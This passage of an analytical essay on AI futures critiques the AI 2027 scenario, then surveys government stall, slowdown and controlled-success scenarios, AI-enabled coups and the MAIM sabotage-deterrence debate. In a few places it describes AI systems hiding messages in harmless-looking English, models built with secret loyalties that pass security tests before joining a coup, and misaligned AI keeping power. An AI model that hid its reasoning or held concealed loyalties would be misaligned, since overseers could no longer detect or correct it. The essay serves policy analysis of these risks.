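P(race | 2025 events) / P(slowdown | 2025 events) = [P(race) / P(slowdown)] × [P(2025 events | race) / P(2025 events | slowdown)]

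The endings share every event up to October 2027, so the last fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. The 2025 results are evidence against an early stall, but they give no information about how a committee would vote or whether a system like Agent-4 would be misaligned. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* adds that nobody can yet grade a claim that a model is aligned the way they can grade a benchmark score.

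One result bears on the decision but isn't visible in the headline number. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the graders thought the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most. A company with rivals that close behind would find it harder to stop and investigate. The slowdown ending also relies on the president absorbing the other companies into one project, which they would have more reason to resist if they were about to win.

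### The conjunction problem

A detailed story contains many claims, and it comes true only if all of them do. Suppose it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. A reader who nods along at every step may feel about 80% sure of the ending.

Real steps depend on one another, but this doesn't always make the full storyline more likely. If each 80% already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance that all ten happen is still 11%. If each 80% is a standalone estimate, that chance could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, depending on how strongly the steps tend to occur together.

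The low figure applies to the exact story, however, and an outcome can have many routes to it. In the story, AI systems start to reason in strings of numbers that people can't read. *AI 2027* notes that they might instead use an efficient artificial language, or learn to hide messages in harmless-looking English. If each of these three had an independent 40% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Other steps hardly matter to the outcome. The committee might face the same choice even if nobody leaked the memo to a newspaper. Readers therefore can't tell how likely loss of control is just from how improbable or convincing the story is.

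In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. On this view, a story is worth writing for the mechanisms and decisions it exposes. In AI 2027, for example, OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so the company can use Agent-3 internally for months without telling the British government. A British official could look for that loophole in a real agreement, however improbable the rest of the plot.

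I find no conflict between this defence and the aim of predictive accuracy, as long as one compares like with like.

 A story with a 1% chance of coming true may still be more accurate than any other story told in the same detail.

### Vivid futures and better decisions

Readers may forget that adding an event to a scenario can't make it more likely. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of this on 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The invasion supplied a plausible cause for the suspension, and the average estimate (geometric mean) for the two events together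 was 0.47%, more than three times the 0.14% for the suspension alone.

The experiment shows that even professionals can mistake a good explanation for a probable one. The participants judged a single sentence and made no decisions, so the experiment doesn't show that scenario exercises make decisions worse. People who compare several futures might be less prone to this error than people who see only one.

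*AI 2027* says that the research and tabletop exercises behind it gave its writers a much better sense of the strategic landscape. That is plausible, but people who have spent months on a project are poor judges of whether it improved their thinking. A fair test would randomly assign some planners to a scenario exercise, give the others the same facts and amount of time, and compare the two groups' plans.

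### Two futures worth wanting

The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, instead used stories to explore two futures that people often mention but rarely work out in detail. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them for its AI Pathways project, drawing on interviews and feedback from 26 contributors. In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own, hoping to get many of the benefits of AGI without its risks. In the d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) pathway, many groups develop technology from the bottom up and prioritise defences.

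Petrini and Erkers claim only that each future is plausible under specific conditions. Both futures belong to controlled success, but they depart from *AI 2027* long before its committee vote. OpenBrain is already selling agents in 2025 and training them to do research, whereas developers on the Tool AI pathway would have to avoid giving their systems that much independence. This raises the question of why a company would hold back if its competitors didn't, which a story about a single vote can leave aside.

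A scenario about a desirable future can easily become wishful thinking. Foresight guarded against this by working out timelines and trade-offs, and by arranging for Metaculus to ask about milestones in each pathway. Forecasters can then judge individual steps without accepting or rejecting the whole scenario.

### The objection from inevitability

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that influential accounts of AI present its course as predetermined and so narrow the range of policies that governments consider. It compares three texts: a warning of extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a manifesto for faster progress by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. The paper does not examine *AI 2027*, but its objection fits parts of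 that scenario. American officials in the story pass up a treaty with China in August 2027 because they would rather extend their lead, and again in the race ending because they think they are winning. Even in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain continues toward superintelligence while some of its researchers beg for more time.

The evidence for the objection is limited. Reading one text per group can show how an argument works, but not whether it changed any government's policy. The charge also fits some of the three texts better than others. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves report that DAIR treats AI as something people can reshape or reject, and that MIRI wants an "off switch", which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. MIRI's prediction of disaster is conditional on people building misaligned superintelligence.

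Kokotajlo and his colleagues can reply that they called *AI 2027* one of many possible futures, gave it two endings and offered prizes for alternatives. But a disclaimer doesn't do much for readers who know only one story, and Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people, including Vice President Vance, read this one. Writing another story is a better reply, and in July 2026 the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under the plan, and that Kokotajlo thinks they should be open about everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

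Lawfare describes "scenario scrutiny" as testing a policy by setting out in detail how it might work in practice. The Canadian workshop's report does not test its own advice to hold off on superintelligence in this way. Plan A widens the debate about how fast AI development should go and who should be able to check it. It still ends with superintelligence, so Foresight's Tool AI pathway is more useful to people who doubt that anyone should build it.

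## Stagnation: what a stall would look like and what it would require

Planners preparing for AI that stops improving need sources beyond *AI 2027* and Plan A. People writing about this use the same words for quite different futures. Here, a *stall* means that the best AI systems hardly improve on what they can already do, a *plateau* means that they improve a good deal more and then level off, and a *slowdown* means that they keep improving, but at a lower rate.

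All three terms are about AI. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "permanent stagnation" for a much larger failure, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. He counted that as an existential catastrophe, but an AI stall that lasted until 2050 would not be one if progress then resumed.

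A plateau can also come from either a technical limit or one imposed by governments. At a technical limit, extra money and chips add little capability until somebody makes a discovery. If governments have imposed the limit, as proposals for an international halt would have them do, anyone who breaks the rules can still make progress, and the temptation to cheat could grow as chips improve and researchers publish new ideas. A change of government can also end an imposed limit.

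### Six slow futures

The Canadian, British and OECD frameworks each contain two scenarios in which progress slows, stops or might be about to.

| Scenario | Progress | Assumed cause | The best AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall (Canada) | Stalls after 2026 | Several obstacles, not named | Slightly better than in 2026 |
| Precarious Precipice (Canada) | Fast, then possibly a plateau | Bottlenecks in a few cognitive abilities | Completes some expert tasks that take hours or days |
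| Slow Burn (UK) | Slows after 2028 | Limits on computing power, current designs and specialised data | Completes tasks that take days in fields such as software |
| Open Frontier (UK) | Slows after 2028 | Conflict that disrupts supply chains and limits computing power | Same as Slow Burn |
| Progress Stalls (OECD) | Stalls soon after 2025 | Limits to current methods, or a collapse in investment | About as capable as in 2025 |
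| Progress Slows (OECD) | Slows after 2025 | Maturing methods and weaker returns for investors | Completes well-defined tasks that take hours or days |

Only AI Stall and Progress Stalls are stalls in the strict sense, and neither is in the British set, so a department that uses only that set never tests its plans against a stall.

AI Stall is also the scenario with the vaguest cause. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that developers run into obstacles and that nobody expects AGI until 2050 or later, but they don't say what the obstacles are. Elsewhere they suggest that a global cyber event or some other catastrophe could stop progress. Such a catastrophe would produce a very different world from AI Stall's prosperous one, where computing is cheap and everyone with a phone can afford AI.

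The cause of a slowdown affects how it would end and how much warning people would get before it did. In Open Frontier, chips are scarce because of conflict in East Asia. New chip factories take years to build, so governments could see the recovery coming. In Slow Burn, developers probably need a new architecture (the basic design of an AI model), and a small team might find one without anyone outside its company noticing.

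The OECD estimates how long the tasks that AI can complete half the time would be by mid-2030. For software, it starts from about two hours in 2025. In Progress Stalls this doubles once, to four hours. In Progress Slows each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If the first takes seven months, which was the trend at the time, then *n* doublings take

7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3 months

With a slowdown, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about 4.7 times in the 57 months from late 2025 to mid-2030, growing from two hours to 52. If it doubled steadily every seven months, it would double about eight times and reach around 560 hours. These results match the OECD's published figures of two days and 24 days. So a slowdown can leave AI with less than a tenth of the task length it would otherwise have reached, but still about 26 times what it had at the start.

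A complete stall is harder to bring about than a slowdown because progress has more than one source. The OECD cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. If that continued for four years with no new chips, developers would get 2⁶ = 64 times as much out of the hardware they already had. For AI to stall, both algorithms and computing power would have to stop improving, or extra resources would have to stop making AI more capable. A chip shortage could slow both, however, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

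### Why the effects would continue

The OECD compares a stall in AI progress to the history of passenger aircraft. Aircraft speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. Yet air travel kept growing for decades after airliners stopped getting faster.

AI has similar room to spread. The Government Office for Science reports that only about one British firm in four used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did. Cass-Beggs and da Mota compare this with electricity, which businesses took a long time to build into the way they worked. They expect AI to spread faster because people already have the phones, computers and connections it needs. People who see AI as a normal technology expect adoption to take decades with or without a stall.

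How quickly people adopt AI could matter more than how good it is. Slow Burn and Open Frontier assume almost identical AI systems. In Slow Burn, firms give those systems little access or autonomy, the economy gains very little, and job losses fall mostly on junior and routine roles. In Open Frontier, firms adapt cheap models to their own needs, growth is considerable, and the most exposed industries lay off junior staff and some middle managers. AI Stall has weaker AI than either, but more economic change than Slow Burn. Scenario writers assumed these outcomes, so they don't prove that adoption matters more than capability, but they do show that a finance ministry can't work out how a stall would affect jobs or tax revenue from the state of the technology alone.

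A stall would limit how dangerous the best AI system is, but misuse could still get worse because more people could have a system that good. The best models are usually closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and can refuse dangerous requests. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have recently matched the best closed models after about three months, according to the Government Office for Science. If closed models stop improving, open-weight models can catch up completely. Criminals can then run a model as good as any in the world on their own machines and remove its safeguards. In Open Frontier, AI can automate cyberattack campaigns lasting weeks, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders.

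The frameworks differ on whether AI would become safer in a stall. In AI Stall, competing companies make their systems much more reliable because customers will pay for reliability. In both British scenarios, investors cut back and safety research suffers. Reliability could improve even as safety research suffers, since a customer who pays for an accurate invoicing system has little reason to pay for research on whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Public money would have to cover more of that research in a stall.

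### Is AI progress stalling?

As of October 2026, AI progress shows no sign of stalling. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). That is a rise of 17 points in about 13 months, slightly faster than the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds since September 2024.

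METR's time horizons also rose quickly. In February 2026, METR measured a horizon of 12 hours, already three times the level at which the OECD's stall scenario stops. METR changed its set of tasks in between, which accounts for part of the gap but probably not most of it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A model with a horizon of 20 hours might get much the same result as one with a horizon of 200. A flat line on METR's chart would therefore not be evidence of a stall, and the chart can't confirm that the old trend has continued either.

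Time horizons also mostly measure structured tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming, as the Government Office for Science points out. In the OECD's estimates for 2025, AI could handle software tasks that take people about two hours, but when operating an ordinary computer it could handle only tasks that take them a minute or two. Progress could stop in one area while continuing in another. In one OECD variant of the stall, AI gets better at mathematics and coding but doesn't learn to manage longer projects.

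The best argument for expecting a slowdown is that some inputs will become scarce. Developers may run out of public human-written text before 2030, though synthetic data could replace some of it. The OECD reports that electricity is likely to start limiting the growth of training runs around 2030, by which time a run could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's did. Money could run short as well. The computing cost of training a leading model grew 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. If the largest run cost $1 billion in 2027 and that growth continued, it would cost about $22 billion in 2030. Investors might pay this if AI were earning enough, but weaker gains would make them hesitate, and less investment would weaken the gains further.

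These limits make a slowdown around 2030 plausible, but they are much weaker evidence for a stall before then. The experts the OECD consulted mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the OECD's "slows" or "continues" scenarios, although some also considered a stall plausible. They relied on information up to October 2025, before the latest year of rapid progress.

### What would count as a stall

A government should write down its test for a stall in advance, so that each disappointing product launch doesn't restart the argument over whether progress has stalled. One reasonable test would have two conditions, both measured over 18 months. The best score on a broad index would rise by no more than 5 points, compared with the 21 points expected from the recent trend. Time horizons would also fail to double on a set of tasks still hard enough to measure them, when even the old trend of doubling every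 seven months would double them at least twice.

To recognise a plateau, officials would need to see strong gains followed by a long enough period of flat scores. A rise of about 10 points in 18 months would suggest a slowdown. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement. A shorter period might fall between two generations of models, while a longer one would delay the response.

Officials would also have to check why the scores were flat. Developers may have paused training or kept their best models private, in which case public results would understate what AI can do. A test may have become so easy that every good model gets nearly full marks. Testers should try models with the tools and software that businesses use, because companies may still be getting more out of existing models.

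A fall in AI share prices is a poor signpost of stagnation, because prices can fall even when AI has not failed. In the Open Frontier scenario, the leading developers lose value in 2028 because cheap open-weight models are good enough for most customers.

Precarious Precipice suggests that the uncertainty might last into 2030, when its experts still disagree. By then, some companies have collapsed after buying expensive AI systems that newer, cheaper ones soon outperformed. A government in that position would have to prepare before the experts agreed.

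### Preparing, institution by institution

**Business and education ministries** would have the most to gain from a stall because they could plan around a technology that stayed the same for several years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend wide adoption, supported by investment in skills and access to data and computing power. But the main obstacles for businesses in Slow Burn are public opposition, unreliable systems, unclear legal liability and the difficulty of reorganising work. A law that settles who pays when an AI system makes a costly mistake might increase adoption more than a software subsidy would.

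**Labour and welfare ministries** would need to help people who have jobs. In both British slow scenarios, displaced workers often have to take a large pay cut when they change careers. Unemployment benefit doesn't help someone who has moved from a £45,000 accounting job to a £28,000 job elsewhere, but a temporary wage supplement would. Ministries would also need to protect routes into professions, because junior workers are the most exposed. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that growth will bring in enough tax revenue to pay for retraining and income support, which may be too optimistic if the economy gains as little as it does in Slow Burn.

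**Cybersecurity and public health agencies** should assume that attackers have AI as good as their own. In AI Stall, attackers benefit more than defenders in both cyberattacks and bioterrorism, because defenders are slow to adopt new tools. In Slow Burn, defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws, and generally keep up with attackers. The recommended measures are to harden computer systems, restrict access to equipment for making biological material, and detect new pathogens sooner. But a stall would also let these agencies prepare for known AI capabilities without new ones appearing every few months.

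**Defence and foreign ministries** would still face a fast-changing battlefield. Autonomous weapons become steadily cheaper in AI Stall, forcing armies to re-equip and giving smaller powers a chance to improve their position. Terrorists could use such weapons to target one group within a mixed population. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call for stronger national and international rules. Negotiators might find these easier to write during a stall, since their definitions would still fit the technology a few years later.

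Finance ministries and central banks should prepare for a fall in AI investment. In Slow Burn, the 2028 correction reduces credit and business investment, and many start-ups fail, but Britain avoids a recession. The Government Office for Science thinks a real downturn is unlikely to be as severe as 2008, partly because technology companies have often paid for their data centres out of profits. This protection would weaken if they borrowed more, so regulators should track how much of the spending is borrowed and which banks and pension funds are exposed. Public services also need a plan for a supplier's bankruptcy. For example, a hospital that schedules operations with a start-up's software needs another way to schedule them as soon as the software stops working.

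AI safety institutes would have to keep testing models and following research, even when successive reports showed little change. In the Precarious Precipice scenario, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to watch AI research for a sudden jump and have a way to slow or pause development. They also recommend incident reporting and joint emergency plans, which countries can set up more calmly while AI is changing slowly.

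### What a government would regret

Suppose AI progress stalls in 2027 and a new architecture restarts rapid progress in 2032. A government that had spent those five years preparing for a long stall would regret some of its choices much more than others.

It would have little reason to regret better cyber and biological defences, because more capable AI would make attacks more dangerous, or wage supplements and income support, because more people would soon need them. Retraining is riskier. The few new roles in both British slow scenarios include integrating AI systems and checking their work. A 40-year-old who spent two years qualifying as an AI auditor might find in 2033 that AI could do most of the auditing. General skills and shorter courses would lose less of their value.

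Rules on autonomous weapons would mostly still be useful, but negotiators should avoid tying them to what machines can do in 2030. A treaty limited to weapons that can recognise a person, for example, might not cover a system that plans an entire campaign. Checking banks for exposure to AI companies would have cost little, and the information would be useful again in the next investment boom.

Adoption is the measure a government could regret most. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list it among their "no regrets" policies, provided that the tools are reliable and that critical systems don't use unreliable ones. But an institution judges reliability by testing a particular model. Suppose a tax office lets a well-understood AI system approve refunds and change records. In 2032 the supplier replaces it with a far more capable model, which inherits all its permissions. The office may have no staff left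 who can do the work by hand, and its evidence that the system is safe comes from the old model.

The government could reduce this risk and still benefit from adoption by requiring a new approval whenever a supplier changes the underlying model, keeping contracts short, and making sure that essential services can run for a time without AI. These precautions would slow adoption somewhat and be a waste if AI never improved again. They would probably still be worth it in tax, health and electricity systems, but perhaps not in an office that uses AI to draft newsletters.

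The government might also regret cutting safety staff. After three years without much progress, a finance minister could easily decide that an AI safety institute no longer needed its best-paid researchers, which would leave the country less prepared for the kind of sudden breakthrough that could follow Slow Burn. A stall is also a good time for alignment research, because researchers can study one generation of models for years before the next arrives. Some of the money spent on that research would be wasted if progress never resumed, but if it did, a government that had dismissed the researchers in 2030 would have to rebuild the team while the new systems were already on sale.

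## Controlled success: who is in control, and what institutions would be needed

The definition of controlled success leaves open who the operators of AI are and what they want.

People who discuss controlled success use "control" in three senses. *Obedience*, the only one this branch requires, means that an AI system does what its operator intends. *Accountability* means that the operator answers to other people, who can find out what the system is doing and stop it. *Benefit* means that the overall result is good for people.

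A president who loses an election might order a force of drones to surround the parliament. If every drone obeyed, where human soldiers might have refused, the president would no longer be accountable. People can also fail to benefit while their government remains accountable. If a parliament voted to let companies automate as they please, a fifth of workers could lose their incomes even if every company obeyed the law. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that AI systems can serve each user faithfully while their combined use harms everyone, because competing companies feel forced to hand over more and more decisions to them. That process could end in gradual disempowerment. A generous dictator might benefit people without being accountable to them, but nobody could correct him if he changed his mind.

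### Four scenarios in which AI obeys

| Scenario | Does the AI obey? | Do its operators answer to others? | Do most people benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Growth (UK) | Generally | Partly, to the US government and under standards shared by allies | Yes, at least until 2030 |
| Transformation Economy (UK) | Generally | Partly, but hardly at all to people outside the United States | As patients, but many lose work |
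| Hypercompetition (Canada) | Yes | As much as before if states own it, hardly at all if companies do | Only if the operators share the gains and avoid war |
| Hyperpower (Canada) | Yes | Only if strong checks exist beforehand | Only if the owner wants it |

Augmented Growth comes closest to success in all three senses. AI mostly helps workers instead of replacing them, so British unemployment stays stable and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. Public services improve, especially health care. The Government Office for Science thinks the economy could grow by up to a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year.

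However, some of this success depends on a shortage of computing power, which limits how much companies can automate. Law and custom also lead them to keep people involved. The Office warns that AI may not keep complementing workers as society adapts to it. A government that built more data centres might therefore get both faster growth and more job losses. Many workers have also lost skills and struggle when their AI systems fail.

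Transformation Economy assumes AI as capable as in Augmented Growth, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market and employers mainly use AI to replace people. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, often at lower pay. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and lower consumer spending cancels almost all the growth that AI should have brought. The scenario benefits patients, shareholders and a minority of skilled professionals, but it would be hard to call it a success for Britain as a whole. The Office chose these outcomes, but the contrast between the two scenarios is still a good reason not to treat capable, obedient AI as a sufficient goal.

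In Hypercompetition, at least two operators have a superintelligent system at about the same time, because several could afford to build one, spies stole the designs, and nobody felt safe enough to attack the others first. Machines could produce enough for everyone to have a high income without working, but the operators decide whether that happens. In the version with company-owned systems, each system belongs to a chief executive and a few colleagues, some of whom may be reckless or hold extreme views. Governments either leave these people alone or have come under their influence, so voters have lost control of the state before any war begins. In the version with state-owned systems, each country keeps whatever oversight it already had.

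Even these operators would have to worry about uncontrolled AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that an uncontrollable superintelligence remains easier to build than a controllable one, so an early use of the obedient systems is to stop anyone from building an uncontrollable one. This could protect everybody, but it could also mean monitoring every large computing facility in the world, which would help someone who wanted to rule the world.

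In the Hyperpower scenario, a single operator has the system improve itself and hold back competitors. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect the faction that controls the first superintelligence to end up controlling both the government and the AI companies, so it might matter little whether the project began in a ministry or a start-up. The operator could serve all of humanity, but one with worse intentions could permanently impose their values on later generations. Nobody could know in advance whether this scenario would count as a success, and if it did not, people would have no way to reverse it.

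### How a small group could seize power

Rulers have always needed other people's help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that a government risks being overthrown if it harms the communities they come from. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance would help a government stop protests before they grow.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways a few people, or even one, could take advantage of this. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him or her. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that then pass every security test, enter military service and later take part in a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the best system to themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons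 design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) illustrates the danger of exclusive access with an example in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next system. It also describes an unplanned seizure of power, in which a government comes to rely on a company's AI for critical operations and political power gradually moves to whoever runs the AI.

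Insiders with exclusive access need a large lead over everyone else, and today's leads are small. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a small lead could grow by itself. If every competitor's resources double once a year, a three-month lead makes the leader 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as strong as the next competitor, and this ratio never changes. But if AI speeds up its own improvement, each doubling might take half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the leader's resources after *t* months are

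24 / (24 − t)

times their starting level. A competitor on the same path three months behind has 24 / (27 − t), so the leader is ahead by a factor of

(27 − t) / (24 − t)

This is 1.25 after 12 months, 1.5 after 18 months and 3 after 22.5 months. Growth would have to slow before month 24, when the formula gives an infinite result. By then the leader might have made the advantage permanent, for example by buying up rare minerals and the best sites for power stations.

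No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case for taking it seriously rests on reasoning about future systems. The plotters would also face obstacles. Someone who wants to rule a country has to control its streets, and an obedient AI in a data centre can't do that without robots, money or human followers. Other companies might have systems good enough to uncover the plot. The plotters would also have to trust their AI with so much power that a misaligned system could keep that power for itself. These obstacles would probably make a coup difficult for the insiders of a single company, but they would be less of a barrier to a head of state who already commands an automated army.

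### Checks inside companies and governments

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend setting rules against using AI for a coup, auditing models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions, instead of one, access to the most capable systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's model would affect only some of the army's systems.

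Inside a company, such rules might prevent a chief executive from removing a model's safeguards without anyone else's approval. The company would record how its staff used the best internal model, and people whose jobs did not depend on the chief executive would read the records. An army could require its AI systems to put the constitution above the commander's orders, with courts deciding disputed cases. This requirement would be of little use if the commander could retrain the systems overnight, so the power to change them would also have to be divided.

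Wider access makes a coup harder but can make other crimes easier. A criminal could steal a system that helps a parliamentary committee detect a plot and use it to attack a power grid. Giving access to a few vetted institutions, such as courts, a legislature and an allied government, would limit that risk better than publishing the model.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise governments to bring AI companies under democratic control before the companies build a superintelligence, because afterwards the companies might control the governments. But they also warn that a leader with both the best AI and the armed forces could subdue any opposition. Nationalisation could give a president both by taking the system away from a chief executive. A legislature considering a nationalisation law would need its own technical staff and its own access to the system from the day the transfer took effect. Cass-Beggs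 and da Mota also suggest favouring whichever developer, public or private, is most likely to resist capture by one faction. A government would have to apply that test to itself as well.

### War between AI powers

Two states with superintelligence could reach a stable standoff. In the state-owned version of Hypercompetition, neither can attack without risking severe damage, and the AI systems might advise both governments that peace is in their interest. The most dangerous period comes earlier, while each side is still guessing how strong the other is.

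Military AI creates more ways for a war to start. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI models can fail in unfamiliar conditions, in ways that are hard to predict or explain. If an American autonomous aircraft attacked a Chinese ship by mistake, American officials might be unable to tell Beijing why, or promise that it wouldn't happen again. The paper therefore calls for states to agree, before they deploy autonomous weapons, on ways to communicate about such failures. Automated forces are also an attractive target for hackers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that hackers could take over a rival's weapons as well as disable them.

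Cass-Beggs and da Mota call for agreements among the leading AI powers that keep AI out of key military decisions. A rule that only people may order a nuclear launch is simple to write, but an inspector would struggle to tell whether the officer giving the order had done more than approve a machine's recommendation. Limits on training very capable systems might be easier to check, because the data centres they require are enormous.

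Inspectors who entered such a data centre could learn commercial or military secrets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest using AI inspectors that examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility is following the rules. They call this speculative. Both countries would first have to trust the AI inspector, which could itself have secret loyalties.

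### The threat of sabotage

The same three authors propose a more forceful approach for the years before such inspections are possible. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power deters the others from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return.

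The argument starts from the claim that a state with the only superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals. It might find their hidden nuclear submarines or learn to shoot down their missiles. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger, so they have a reason to stop the project whether or not the project is likely to succeed. They also have the means to stop it, because a leading project needs huge data centres that are difficult to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface, and saboteurs could strike during construction. A state that understands this should expect sabotage and hold back from such a project.

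Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions. It begins with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. The victim may mistake this sabotage for bad luck because training results are hard to predict. Next come open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. To prevent accidental escalation, each side should make clear what it would do and when, build data centres away from cities, and keep advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says the regime also requires states to limit AI development at home.

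Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on the threat to strike first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could win by striking first, so a doctrine of early strikes contradicts that lesson. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM is pre-emptive but argue that critics shouldn't judge it by the standards of retaliation.

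#### Would governments know when to strike?

A better training method is harder to detect than a missile test because it may exist only on a few researchers' computers. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM assumes, and the Modern War Institute lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first limits of the comparison with nuclear deterrence. MAIM's main threshold is fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, and that most laboratories are easy to spy on.

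The second half of this answer is fragile, because *Superintelligence Strategy* also urges developers to protect their model weights from criminals and terrorists. Security that kept out a determined criminal group might also make it harder for foreign intelligence agencies to see what developers are doing. Agreed inspections could make up for this, but until they existed, each improvement in security would make rivals more nervous.

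#### Would the threat deter anyone?

Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry. It is a weaker objection to using hackers or insiders to delay a single project, though a delayed project can start again.

Even a capable saboteur might fail to deter. RAND critics quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state which stops voluntarily loses its programme, and so does a state whose rivals sabotage it. It might as well try. Let *V* be the value of winning the race compared with giving up, *C* the additional cost of suffering sabotage compared with giving up, and *s* the chance that sabotage succeeds. Racing is worthwhile if

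(1 − s)·V > s·C, or s < V / (V + C)

If the additional cost is a tenth of the prize, rivals need a success rate above 91% to make racing a bad bet. If the cost equals the prize, just over 50% is enough. The ladder is partly a way to raise *C*, since a state that ignores warnings faces harsher measures. Leaders who feared losing control of their own system would also assign a lower *V*. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival, because defending against sabotage takes money and time, and the threat may push the rival towards safer methods.

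#### Could sabotage start a war?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if decision-makers already believe in it. A leader who has never accepted that a data centre is a legitimate target would see an attack on one as aggression and could respond with nuclear threats. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence is dangerous whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and *Against racing to AGI* agrees that a race raises the risk of escalation. That is a reason to avoid an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that a public threat of sabotage is better than a promise not to attack.

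MAIM would also be temporary. As chips and algorithms improve, smaller projects could become dangerous, and saboteurs would have to find more targets. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that the standoff could last some years while states built something more stable. *Against racing to AGI* argues that those years would be risky too, because each power would want AI that strongly favoured its own side and policed rivals, which might encourage the systems to seek power.

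Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines public commitments by rivals not to attack each other's AI progress, better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. He would disperse, conceal and harden AI facilities so that nobody could disable them in a first strike. This contradicts MAIM, in which those facilities must stay vulnerable and fortifying them counts as a provocation.

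The disagreement is mainly about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so that no country ever gets a sudden and complete advantage. If he is right, there will be no clear moment to strike. If autonomous research does produce a sudden leap, his pledges will be hard to keep when they matter most. Nobody can settle this yet, but under MAIM, governments would accept a standing risk of war on the assumption that a sudden leap will happen. They could adopt its safer parts without the threats, by building data centres away from cities, talking regularly about which projects alarm them, and developing inspection methods.

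### Income and bargaining power without wages

The loss of wages would also affect the state. Suppose an employer replaces an employee who earns £40,000 with an AI service that costs £10,000 a year, which raises its profit by £30,000. If the government collected 30% of her wages, or £12,000, and now collects 25% of the extra profit, or £7,500, it loses £4,500 a year before paying her any benefits. If the AI supplier has little competition and charges £35,000, the employer's profit rises by only £5,000 and the government collects £1,250. Most of the gain then goes to the supplier, which in Transformation Economy is American.

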